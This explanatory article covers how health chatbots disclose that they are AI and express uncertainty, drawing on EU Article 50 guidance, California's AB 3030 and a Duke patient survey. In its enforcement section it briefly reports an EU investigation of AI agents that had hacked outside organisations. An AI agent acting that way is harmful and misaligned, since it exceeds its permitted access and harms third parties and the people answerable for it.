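# How health chatbots should disclose that they are AI and how sure they are

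## What identity disclosures, disclaimers, uncertainty statements and apologies tell a patient

A health chatbot is software that answers questions about symptoms, medicines or test results in everyday language, or writes to patients on behalf of a clinic. Many newer ones use a large language model, a kind of AI that writes new text for each question. Their replies can look exactly like a nurse's, so lawmakers, doctors and designers have had to decide what a chatbot should disclose about itself: that it is software, what its messages are presented as, and how certain its advice is. These are separate matters, but a short message can easily blur them together.

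Suppose a patient who takes one tablet a day forgets it, and the clinic's automated assistant sends this text:

> I'm sorry, I'm only an AI and I may be wrong. Take the missed tablet as soon as you remember, unless the next one is due within a few hours. Do not take two tablets to make up for it. This is not medical advice.

The two sentences in the middle are sound as a general rule. They match the guidance that the Specialist Pharmacy Service of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) gives health professionals for most medicines taken once or twice a day. The patient learns nothing about the tablet from the other 15 words, which are about a third of the message.

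### The message taken apart

"I'm only an AI" is an identity disclosure, a statement that the sender or author of a message is an AI system. The patient can gather from it that no nurse wrote the reply, and perhaps that no nurse will see the patient's answer. That matters a good deal to someone who has just taken three tablets by mistake and is about to text back. The word "only" adds a judgement about quality, which a reader could take as a reason to discount the dosing advice, although coming from software doesn't make the advice less correct. The patient also can't tell from the phrase whether a pharmacist approved the wording.

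"This is not medical advice" is a disclaimer, a general statement that limits what the message claims to be. It is odd in a message that gives two instructions about a prescription medicine, though a clinic may want it for its own protection. At best, the patient can infer that a clinician's word should count for more, but not which clinician to ask or when. A referral, meaning advice to contact a clinician or an emergency service, is more useful. For example, "If this tablet is a blood thinner, ring the pharmacist before taking it late" specifies who needs help and what they should do. A clinic can include a referral with or without a disclaimer.

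An uncertainty statement should tell the patient how likely a particular piece of advice is to be right, or what would change it. "I may be wrong" does neither. It is true of any message, so the patient can't act on it. A more specific uncertainty exists for a missed dose of amlodipine, a common once-a-day tablet for high blood pressure, because official advice differs. The NHS, on its *Amlodipine* page (last reviewed in June 2026), tells patients to skip the missed dose and take the next one as usual. Singapore's public health portal, HealthHub, in its *Amlodipine* leaflet (last reviewed in March 2026), tells them to take the missed dose as soon as they remember. Both warn against taking two doses to catch up.

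Whether to take the late tablet depends on the medicine and, for amlodipine, on whose leaflet the patient reads. The rule against doubling up is firmer and holds unless a prescriber has said otherwise. "I may be wrong" casts equal doubt on both pieces of advice, even though the NHS warns that an extra dose of amlodipine can be dangerous. "This is the usual rule for once-a-day tablets, but some differ, so check your leaflet" is slightly longer but limits the doubt to the advice about the late tablet. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service also tells clinicians to check the leaflet first when they have to answer this question.

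The remaining phrase, "I'm sorry", apologizes for no clear reason, since the clinic has done nothing wrong and the patient merely forgot a tablet. The patient might read it as sympathy, or as regret in advance for a mistake nobody has made yet. An apology would make sense if the assistant had wrongly told the patient yesterday to take two tablets, but even then the patient would need the correction much more than the apology. When there has been no error, an apology may make the patient look for one.

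### Who, or what, is sending

The same statement means different things depending on the kind of system that sends it. For scripted reminders, staff write the messages in advance, and software sends them when a date arrives or a refill is overdue. A pharmacist can choose the right wording for each medicine beforehand, which removes most of the need to hedge. "I'm only an AI" might be inaccurate for such a system, since sending a stored message on a schedule doesn't require AI. The system is more likely to send a correct message to the wrong patient than to send an incorrect message.

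A generative chatbot composes each reply when the patient asks, so nobody at the clinic sees the wording before the patient does. In May 2026 Reid Health (2026), an American health system, gave its patients a chatbot of this kind called Emmie, made by its electronic records supplier, Epic. Emmie uses patients' own medical records to answer questions such as what a test result means or what the doctor said about their blood pressure. Announcing the launch, Reid's vice president for information, Muhammad Siddiqui, warned that free online AI "can also sound certain when it's actually incomplete or wrong". Access to the records helps make Emmie's answers more complete, but a fluent answer from any chatbot, including one run by a health system, can still sound more certain than it should.

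Authorship is less clear when a clinician sends text that AI has drafted. Epic also sells a tool for this, called Augmented Response Technology (ART). According to WashU IT, the computing department of Washington University in St. Louis, ART reads the patient's message and relevant parts of the medical record, then drafts a reply. Clinicians across the university and its partner BJC receive more than five million patient messages a year, which explains the tool's appeal. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, the tool drafts notes explaining laboratory and imaging results, which clinicians can review, edit and personalise. The patient sees a doctor's name whether the clinician rewrote the whole draft or only glanced at it before sending. Some laws have a human-review exemption, which lifts the duty of identity disclosure when a qualified person has checked the AI's text.

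People also ask about their health on general-purpose chatbots, which were not built for clinical use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* collected a year of ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026, from an opt-in panel in the United States. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, the largest share of any of 28 subjects, and 49% of the people studied had at least one conversation that touched on it. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a nationally representative survey from the same summer, found that 34% of American adults reported using chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

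Someone who has opened ChatGPT and typed in a question hardly needs a notice that the answer comes from AI. They still have to decide how far to believe it, and an uncertainty statement or a referral could help. The difference between a general chatbot and a clinic's own is also shrinking. Since July 2026, eligible American users have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

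### Trust, reliance and adherence

Whether any of these statements does good depends on whether one looks at trust, reliance or adherence. Trust is how reliable a person says a source or message is. Reliance is how closely a person's decision follows the system's advice, right or wrong. Adherence is whether a person does what the health advice recommends, and the evidence for it has to be behaviour.

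Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people deciding with AI advice, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) ties trust to a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, but a person with little of that willingness may still rely on the advice because nothing better is available. A patient who has missed a tablet and needs advice at midnight, when the pharmacy is shut, is in roughly that position.

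Researchers have several ways to put a number on reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two that begin by asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. The weight of advice is for answers on a continuous scale, and measures how far a person moves:

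weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a patient first thinks a tablet is safe to take up to 2 hours late, the assistant says 6 hours, and the patient settles on 5, the weight of advice is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patient ignored the advice, and 1 means the patient adopted it fully. The weight of advice doesn't show whether the patient was right to change their answer. To judge that, a researcher has to know whether the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis therefore define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

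Adherence is also different from reliance. *Medication nonadherence* (Chapman and Chan, 2025) starts from the World Health Organization's 2003 definition of adherence as how closely a person's behaviour matches recommendations agreed with a healthcare provider. An English patient on amlodipine who takes the late tablet because of the clinic's text has relied on the text but gone against the NHS's advice for that medicine. Another patient might ignore the text, read the leaflet and adhere perfectly.

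It follows that a drop in trust is neither good nor bad in itself. Suppose a clinic sends advice to 100 patients, and it is right for 90 of them and wrong for 10. A vague warning leads one in five to disregard it, and they have no way of telling which group they are in. On average 18 people then ignore good advice and 2 escape bad advice. More generally, let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *L* the loss from ignoring right advice and *H* the harm from following wrong advice. A warning that puts people off evenly does more good than harm only if

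(1 − *p*) × *H* > *p* × *L*

If the probability *p* that the advice is right is 0.9, ignoring it is the better choice only when following wrong advice would do more than nine times as much harm as ignoring right advice. That could easily be true when a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning, but it is much less plausible when the chatbot reminds someone to take a daily tablet.

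The result changes if patients mainly doubt the ten wrong answers. A specific uncertainty statement might achieve this, unlike a blanket one, but only if the chatbot is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right. Without calibration, readers have to identify the wrong answers themselves. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 44% of American adults were not too confident, or not at all confident, that they could tell true from false in health information from AI chatbots.

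### Ratings, intentions and acts

An experimenter could test the missed-tablet message by asking people to rate its reliability from 1 to 7, which measures trust. Asking whether they would take the late tablet measures their stated intention. Fitting the bottle with a cap that logs each opening comes close to observing what they do, but it costs far more, which is one reason ratings and stated intentions are so commonly used.

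The gaps between these measures are wide. *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?* cites a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, in which intentions explained 18% of the variation in health behaviour. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 and leaves most of the variation unexplained. People's reports of their past behaviour are also imperfect. Chapman and Chan describe an American study of medication to prevent HIV in which urine tests pointed to missed doses in 12% to 15% of patients who had reported taking every one. Pharmacy records don't depend on memory, but they show only that someone collected the tablets, not that anyone took them.

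Studies also use different scales, and to compare them researchers often convert a difference into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average):

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose one group rates the missed-tablet advice 5.2 out of 7 on average without an AI label, and a second group rates it 4.9 with the label. If the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is the difference between the averages divided by 1.5, so 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

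Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, also recommends a more intuitive reading of an effect size, as the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group gives a higher score than a random person from the other group. With no difference between the groups, the chance is 50%. If the scores follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, it is about 56% at *d* = 0.2 and 64% at *d* = 0.5. The groups overlap heavily in both cases, and in the invented example both still rate the message well above the middle of the scale.

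The labels "small" and "medium" are rough. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that Jacob Cohen, the statistician who proposed them, acknowledged that the thresholds were arbitrary. A small effect that recurs often can also add up to more than a large, rare one. Lakens gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicide with a *d* of only 0.1. What is measured therefore matters as much as the size of the effect. A *d* of 0.2 on a trust rating may make no difference to whether patients take their tablets, while the same *d* on doses taken across a large health system would be worth considerable effort to gain or avoid.

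### The claim to know, and the cost of a bad notice

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, published in August 2026, found that people are unsure whether AI is involved in their care and want to be told. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that 72% of adults in that survey called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them, rising to 81% for AI that makes diagnoses and 80% for AI that explains laboratory results. These are stated preferences and don't show what people would do with the information.

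Patients have a claim to be told that a chatbot is an AI, and not only because they might act on the information. A patient who believes a nurse is replying may confide things meant for a nurse, or wait for a reply that no person will write. Leaving that belief uncorrected is a kind of deception, even if the dosing advice is perfect. The European Union and several American states legally require some of these systems to disclose that they are AI.

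However, a badly designed notice may itself do harm. "I'm only an AI" is an honest disclosure, but it could harm a patient's health by leading them to skip a tablet that the chatbot was right to recommend. If the same line appears under every message, patients might stop reading it, and the clinic would then meet its duty to disclose without informing anyone. Making the notice more prominent would make it harder to overlook, but might also put more patients off advice they should follow.

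## The European Union's rule that chatbots must say they are AI

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, but Article 50, on transparency, has applied only since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(1), which covers chatbots, anyone who supplies an AI system that deals directly with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The rule isn't specific to health, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, include healthcare chatbots among their examples.

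The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they will probably still be quite influential in practice. In *Part 1*, a commentary on the draft version, the Irish law firm William Fry expected national authorities to follow the guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure.

The rule applies to the "provider", which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, whether free or paid. A clinic that buys a ready-made chatbot and uses it as supplied is a "deployer" and has no duty under Article 50(1). A hospital that builds its own chatbot is a provider, as is a clinic that commissions one and puts its own name on it. American companies must also comply if they sell in the EU or if people there use their systems' output.

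### The four-part test

A system falls under Article 50(1) if it meets all four of these conditions: it is an AI system, its provider intends it to interact, it does so directly, and it does so with "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies.

Simple automation is not an AI system. The European Commission's examples are an out-of-office email and quick replies that software picks by fixed rules. The article therefore does not cover a text line that answers the word REFILL with the pharmacy's opening hours, even if the reply sounds conversational.

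Interaction means a two-way exchange in which a person can give input and the system responds to it in context. A single question and answer is enough, and the system may start the exchange. Spam filters and doors that open by facial recognition don't interact in this sense. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, also excludes systems that merely collect data or give automated responses.

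The interaction is direct when the AI system itself communicates with the person. If a receptionist uses AI to help word a reply, the patient is interacting with the receptionist.

"Natural persons" includes patients, doctors, and a daughter who types in questions for her father. The term excludes communication between machines, such as when a triage program sends a summary to the hospital's scheduling software and no person reads it.

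### Text that a person has checked

Many clinic messages are written partly by AI and partly by clinicians. The European Commission wants the AI-generated replies disclosed unless humans, acting as the patient's main contacts, have properly reviewed and sent them. If a nurse reads, corrects and sends an AI draft, the message needs no AI notice. The notice is still required if the nurse only monitors outgoing messages, even if the nurse could stop one.

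Much depends on what "properly" means, but the Commission doesn't define it for private messages. It does define human review for a different rule, Article 50(4), which covers AI-generated text that an organisation publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. Public health is one of those matters, and one example in the guidelines is a lifestyle website's article comparing the effects of diets on a disease. The organisation must label such text as AI-generated unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or body holds editorial responsibility for it. Review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. A spelling check or a cursory approval isn't enough. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the sign-off.

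Article 50(4) doesn't apply to a letter to one patient, because the letter isn't published text. Its definition of review is still the best hint available of what "properly reviewed" might mean in Article 50(1). By that standard, a doctor who glances at a draft from a tool such as Epic's ART and presses send hasn't reviewed it, and the message should carry a notice. A regulator might not adopt this definition. If it did, clinics would have to spend some of the time that the drafting tool saves on reviewing its drafts. California has its own human-review exemption for clinic messages.

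### What counts as telling someone

Providers may choose the form of the notice, but it must be clear (noticeable and easy to understand) and distinguishable (easy to pick out from everything else on the screen). People must receive it no later than their first interaction. The European Commission accepts a plain banner or opening line such as "You are interacting with an AI system", a label at the top of an email, or a spoken "This is an AI-powered assistant" at the start of a call. It recommends placing the notice near the box where people type. A distinctive tone on the telephone can help blind callers, but it isn't enough on its own.

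Several common disclosure practices are not enough on their own. A sentence in the terms and conditions often goes unread, and only software can detect a digital watermark. The word "assistant" is too vague, since a clinic's assistant may well be a person. "Services on this website use AI" doesn't tell patients whether a particular reply came from AI. "This system uses LLMs" is unclear to readers who don't know the abbreviation for large language models.

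Besides giving an opening notice, the system must disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or the exchange suggests that the person is confused. A patient who types "Is that the nurse I saw on Tuesday?" should be told that they are talking to an AI, even if a banner at the top of the screen already says so. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to use the system, the provider must consider their needs when designing the notice. This applies to almost any system open to the public.

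The missed-tablet text from the clinic's assistant would probably comply with Article 50(1), because "I'm only an AI" is plain enough and appears in the first message. A separate label, such as "AI message from your clinic", would also meet the requirement and would be easier to notice than half a sentence between an apology and a hedge. The article does not require the rest of the 15 words, including "I'm sorry", "This is not medical advice" and the word "only".

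The article also doesn't require chatbots to state how uncertain they are, which fits poorly with its purpose. Following the Act's preamble, the European Commission explains that the notice should help people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid relying on it too much, and "calibrate their trust". Yet a symptom chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 can carry the same notice as one that is right 60 times in 100. Knowing that the sender is software helps patients realize, for example, that a warm and fluent reply doesn't mean anyone has thought about their case, but it doesn't help them judge which chatbot to believe or which of its answers to doubt.

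Other laws can cover some of what Article 50 does not. Consumer and data protection law still apply alongside Article 50(1), and some health chatbots also fall under medical device law. Complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful in other respects.

### One notice or several

It is less clear how often a health chatbot should repeat the notice. In paragraph 39 of its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to keep notices in proportion, so that users don't get so used to them that they stop seeing them, an effect known as "banner blindness". In paragraph 40, the Commission says that one prominent notice before a person's first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases, but that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier contexts. These include health advice, financial advice, insurance and legal assistance, as well as conversations with children,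 elderly people, people with disabilities or people with low literacy, and sustained exchanges in which users may be distressed.

A symptom chatbot open to the public can meet several of these descriptions in a single evening, so reminders are closer to normal than exceptional for health chatbots.

The two aims conflict if a reminder means the same sentence at fixed intervals. In a conversation of 20 replies, a patient who sees a notice under every reply may learn to skip it. The Commission sets no interval and cites no study of how many notices people will read, and the experimental evidence on habituation comes from elsewhere. However, it pairs periodic reminders with "context-aware disclosures", and for voice systems it specifically suggests reminders after interruptions and changes in the system's role. Under this approach, the same 20 replies might include notices only at the start,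 when the patient comes back after lunch, and when the chatbot moves from booking appointments to asking about chest pain. Because the patient could have formed a wrong idea of who is replying at each of these points, this timing removes much of the conflict between the two aims.

The Commission puts health advice on the list because users run a greater risk of being misled, but it doesn't specify what they might be misled about. A well-timed reminder addresses the risk that a patient takes the chatbot for a nurse, but it tells nothing new to a patient who has known since the opening line that the adviser is an AI and still believes its wrong advice. For that patient, the space would be better used for a referral or an explanation of what would change the advice.

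The guidelines are also unclear about people who return. Paragraph 40 refers to the first interaction with a particular person, but in a later passage the Commission asks for a notice at least once at the start of each interactive session. A patient who consults a chatbot every morning would see a single notice under the first reading and at least 365 a year under the second. A cautious provider will presumably follow the stricter reading. The Commission also suggests a small permanent label where the context and risks justify it. This would interrupt nobody, but people tend to stop noticing such labels.

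### When the AI is too obvious to need a notice

Article 50(1) waives the duty to disclose when it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI system. This standard is close to the "average consumer" in EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people it didn't have in mind, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice. The European Commission reserves the exception for cases that leave almost no doubt. It isn't enough that most people know chatbots exist, because they may still fail to recognise one in conversation.

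The Commission's examples of obvious AI include a tool that supports diagnosis and suggests treatments, and that only properly trained health professionals can use. These users know they are using AI. Just as important, none of them are vulnerable members of the public.

A public health chatbot doesn't meet that last condition, because its users may include a confused 85-year-old or a child using a parent's phone. The Commission considers that a provider can't rely on the exception when the audience includes vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with an AI. So the same model could need a notice in the patients' app but not in the hospital's diagnostic tool. If the hospital later opened the diagnostic tool to patients, that tool would need a notice too.

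This is stricter than most people who open ChatGPT need, but one line takes only a second to read and may matter a good deal to someone frail or confused. For paid services the exception may make little difference, since consumer law can require the seller to disclose before the contract that a service runs on AI, even when that is obvious.

### A reminder, a symptom chatbot and an agent

A tablet reminder that a pharmacist wrote and software sends at eight each morning isn't an AI system, because it is only stored text on a timer. If the patient can't answer, there is no interaction either. Adding "Reply 1 if you have taken it" changes little, since a fixed rule handles the reply. But if the clinic lets a language model answer whatever patients text back, the model's replies are AI output in a two-way exchange, and the patient needs a notice with the first of them at the latest. Putting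 the notice in the reminder itself would be safer, because the patient would know before deciding what to confide.

A generative symptom chatbot on a public website meets all four conditions, and the obviousness exception does not apply. The provider must show a notice at the start and should plan for reminders. If a clinic bought the chatbot off the shelf, the manufacturer is responsible for the notice under Article 50(1), although the clinic's patients will be the ones misled if it is missing.

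An AI agent that emails patients, say to rearrange appointments and chase missing test results, is the most demanding of the three. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence. The European Commission wants an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A label at the top of the email reading "AI agent writing for Dr Novak's practice" would cover both. Each patient needs the notice at their own first interaction with the agent. The agent may also write to people its provider didn't anticipate, such as a patient's employer or a clerk at an insurance company. If the provider can't tell in advance whom the agent will contact, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

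William Fry, commenting on similar wording in the draft, observed that this moves the duty from cases where contact with a person is certain to cases where it is merely plausible. The firm also pointed out that the Act doesn't mention agents. A provider could therefore argue in court that the Commission has gone beyond Article 50(1), particularly over naming the person behind the agent, since the article only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. A clinic still has good reason to name itself, because patients would be wise to ignore an email about their test results from an AI that doesn't say who is behind it.

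If a member of staff properly reviews each email and sends it as the patient's main contact, the patient is no longer interacting directly with the AI, so the duty to disclose does not apply. Approving a batch of 200 emails at the end of the day would probably not meet those conditions.

### Fines and enforcement

A provider that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two limits, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. Regulators setting a fine must weigh how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate. Chatbots already on the market got no extra time to comply with the disclosure rule. A grace period to 2 December 2026 covered only the separate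 duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

Who enforces the rule depends partly on who made the chatbot and its underlying model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is in the first group because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a symptom chatbot that a small company builds on another firm's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that the EU's own institutions use. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that national authorities can demand documents and source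 code, order corrections and impose penalties, and that they must accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

Some countries were slow to set these authorities up. Each member state had to designate a market surveillance authority, which enforces rules such as Article 50, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test and certify AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, nine of the 27 had designated both on 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline. Twelve, including Germany and France, had partly done so, and six had designated neither. Slovenia was one of the nine, and its communications agency, AKOS, has since published guidance for providers and users, *Odgovori na pogosta vprašanja o preglednosti sistemov umetne inteligence*.

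The first enforcement of the Act has dealt with matters other than chatbot disclosure. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that on 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information on safety, security and copyright. An investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations followed in October, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a fine or a named case under Article 50 for any chatbot, including health chatbots.

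## AI-written messages from a clinic: California's rule and the Duke survey

California's Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030) has regulated AI-written clinic messages since 1 January 2025, well before Article 50 applied in Europe. It is narrower than the European rule because it covers only what healthcare organisations send to patients about their health. But it is more exact about where the notice must go, and it requires the sender to explain how to reach a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the text. Drafting tools such as Epic's ART show each draft to a clinician, so many patients in California could receive AI-drafted messages for years without seeing a notice.

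### Which messages need a notice

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires health facilities (such as hospitals), clinics, doctors in solo practice, and group practices to give a notice when they use generative AI to produce a written or spoken message about "patient clinical information". The law doesn't list insurers or the makers of health apps. A patient who asks a clinic's chatbot and ChatGPT the same question can therefore expect a notice under this law only from the clinic.

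Patient clinical information means information about a patient's health status and excludes administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. An AI-written explanation of a potassium result therefore needs a notice, but an AI-written offer of a Thursday appointment doesn't. A message such as "Please come in on Thursday, because your potassium is high" contains both kinds of information, so a careful clinic would add the notice. The law doesn't cover scripted reminders because generative AI doesn't write them.

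The position of the notice depends on the medium:

| Type of message | Where the notice must appear |
|---|---|
| Letter, email or other occasional message | Prominently at the beginning of each one |
| Chat or other continuous online exchange | Prominently on screen throughout |
| Telephone call or other audio | Spoken at the start and again at the end |
| Video | Prominently on screen throughout |

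Audio includes voicemails, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), a news column in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*.

The statute's "disclaimer" is an identity disclosure, since it must indicate that generative AI produced the message. A clinic that writes only "This is not medical advice" hasn't complied.

The European Commission left open how often a health chatbot should repeat its notice. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024), interprets California's law as requiring a notice on every AI-written clinical message, whatever the patient has received before. On that reading, a patient who gets 40 such emails in a year should see 40 notices. An inspector can easily check this, but the law doesn't address the risk that patients stop reading the notices after the first few.

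Each message must also give clear instructions for contacting a human healthcare provider, an employee or another "appropriate person". A receptionist's telephone number could be enough. This is less than a referral because the message doesn't have to say when patients should contact someone, and the law sets no opening hours or response times. The instructions can still help a patient who, for example, has just taken three tablets by mistake.

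The missed-tablet text from the clinic's assistant would fail on this point if a Californian clinic sent it unreviewed. "I'm only an AI" would probably pass as the notice, but the patient has no number to call. A compliant version could be shorter than the original:

> Generative AI wrote this message. To speak to a nurse, call 555-0142. Take the missed tablet as soon as you remember, unless the next one is due within a few hours. Do not take two tablets to make up for it.

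The opening uses 12 words, while the original used 15 for its apology, hedge and disclaimer. Like the European rule, AB 3030 doesn't require an uncertainty statement.

### The exemption and its limits

A clinic can leave out the notice and the contact instructions if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message. A nurse can do this, but a receptionist can't. The law doesn't define reviewing or require the clinic to keep a record of it. The European Commission, by contrast, asks for proper review by someone who is also the patient's main contact.

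The statute also doesn't specify when the review must happen, though Morgan Lewis takes it to mean before the message is sent. That is surely the sensible reading, since a correction the next morning doesn't help a patient who acted on the advice overnight. Under that reading, a chatbot replying in real time can't use the exemption.

AB 3030 sets no fines of its own and gives patients no express right to sue. The state can act against hospitals and clinics that break the law under its existing powers over licensed facilities. The Medical Board of California, or its counterpart for osteopathic physicians, handles violations by doctors. A patient would rarely have grounds to complain, because an unlabelled message looks the same whether a nurse checked it or the clinic broke the law.

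### What California changed in 2026

The legislature hasn't amended the notice rule. The history line in *California § 1339.75*, the copy of the section in the legal database Counsel Stack, lists only the original 2024 act. Two AI laws that the governor signed in September 2026 don't change the rule, though both matter to clinics.

The text of AB 1979 on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 1979*, 2026) requires clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. Clinics also must not let AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. These restrictions don't apply to communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders or messages about an updated record. The act presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for Californian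 laws signed the year before.

An AB 3030 notice therefore can't make every message lawful. Suppose an AI system tells a patient to halve a dose of blood-pressure medicine, in a message that has a prominent notice and a telephone number but that no clinician has seen. If changing the dose requires a licence, the clinic has broken the new law. The message may have been unlawful even before that law, since the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the bill explains that existing law bars AI from practising medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients.

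AB 1979 also brings health chatbots marketed to consumers under California's medical privacy law. It treats the companies offering them as healthcare providers only under that law, so it doesn't extend the notice duty to those companies.

The other new law, AB 1609, starts on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses must disclose that a customer-service chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. When a customer asks for a human agent, they must also make a good-faith effort to connect the customer with one within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment with one within a business day.

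Few clinics are large enough for AB 1609 to cover. Hospitals are exempt when their messages concern care, appointments, billing or related matters. The law's definition of a hospital doesn't include clinics, so a very large chain of outpatient clinics could be covered, at least when its chatbot handles bookings and bills. A booking chatbot at such a chain may therefore need a notice under AB 1609, while the same chatbot at a hospital needs none under either law, because AB 3030 doesn't cover scheduling.

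### What patients at Duke thought of the label

Patients may like AI-written messages less if clinics label them. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. In late 2023 they sent surveys to 2,511 members of a volunteer patient panel at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded.

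Each survey showed an invented patient message and a reply. The messages covered three topics of increasing seriousness, which were a routine refill, a medicine's side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote one set of replies in their usual manner. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote the other set, which study physicians checked for accuracy and changed minimally. The researchers then added a statement that a human had written the reply, a statement that AI had, or no statement, regardless of the real author, so some labels were false. Three topics, two authors and three labelling conditions made 18 combinations. Participants received up to three of them over three weeks, one for each topic, and rated each reply from 1 to 5.

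The false labels made it possible to separate what people thought of the text from what they thought of its supposed author. People preferred the AI's text, which scored 0.30 points higher than the physicians' for satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for feeling cared for. But the AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label (0.05 to 0.22), and by 0.09 compared with no label (0.01 to 0.17).

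These differences are small. The 0.13-point difference is about 3% of the scale's range. People were satisfied with 78% of the replies labeled as AI, 82% of those labeled as human, and 81% of those with no label.

Cavalier and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction between author and label. An interaction would mean that the effect of the label depends on who wrote the text, for example if people minded an AI label on the AI's wordier replies but not on a doctor's brief ones. Without one, the two effects simply add up. Taking a doctor's text with a human label as zero, the averages imply roughly these differences in satisfaction:

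| | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's text | 0 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| AI's text | +0.30 | +0.26 | +0.17 |

On these figures, an honestly labelled AI reply still scores higher than an honestly labelled reply from a doctor. A clinic that switches from doctors' unlabelled replies to labelled AI ones would gain about 0.2 points, which is about 0.1 less than if it left off the label.

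That arithmetic assumes there is no interaction, and the survey wasn't well suited to detecting one. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so in a balanced experiment its margin of error is about twice that of the label effect. The comparison of AI and human labels had a margin of nearly 0.09 points either way, which suggests about 0.17 for the interaction. The survey would more likely than not have missed an interaction as large as the label effect itself. Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small. The same caution applies to their finding that the label's effect didn't vary significantly with the topic. They had expected patients to accept AI more readily for a refill than for a possible cancer.

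The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, so people may have preferred them for their length and warmth, which a doctor with more time could also provide. Physicians had checked the replies, so the survey can't show how patients would react to AI messages with mistakes in them. A person reading about an imaginary scan may also care less about who wrote the reply than someone waiting for their own result.

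The panel was also unusual. Its median age was 57, and about four in five of those whose education was recorded had a degree. GPT-3.5 is now out of date, and many more people have used chatbots for health questions than in 2023, so both effects could be different today. Cavalier and colleagues expected authorship to matter less as patients grew used to AI replies. Above all, the survey measured satisfaction and did not test whether anyone would have followed the advice.

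### "Written by Dr. T."

The Duke team also asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI's part in a message. Of the 893 who answered, 33% put this one first:

> This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools.

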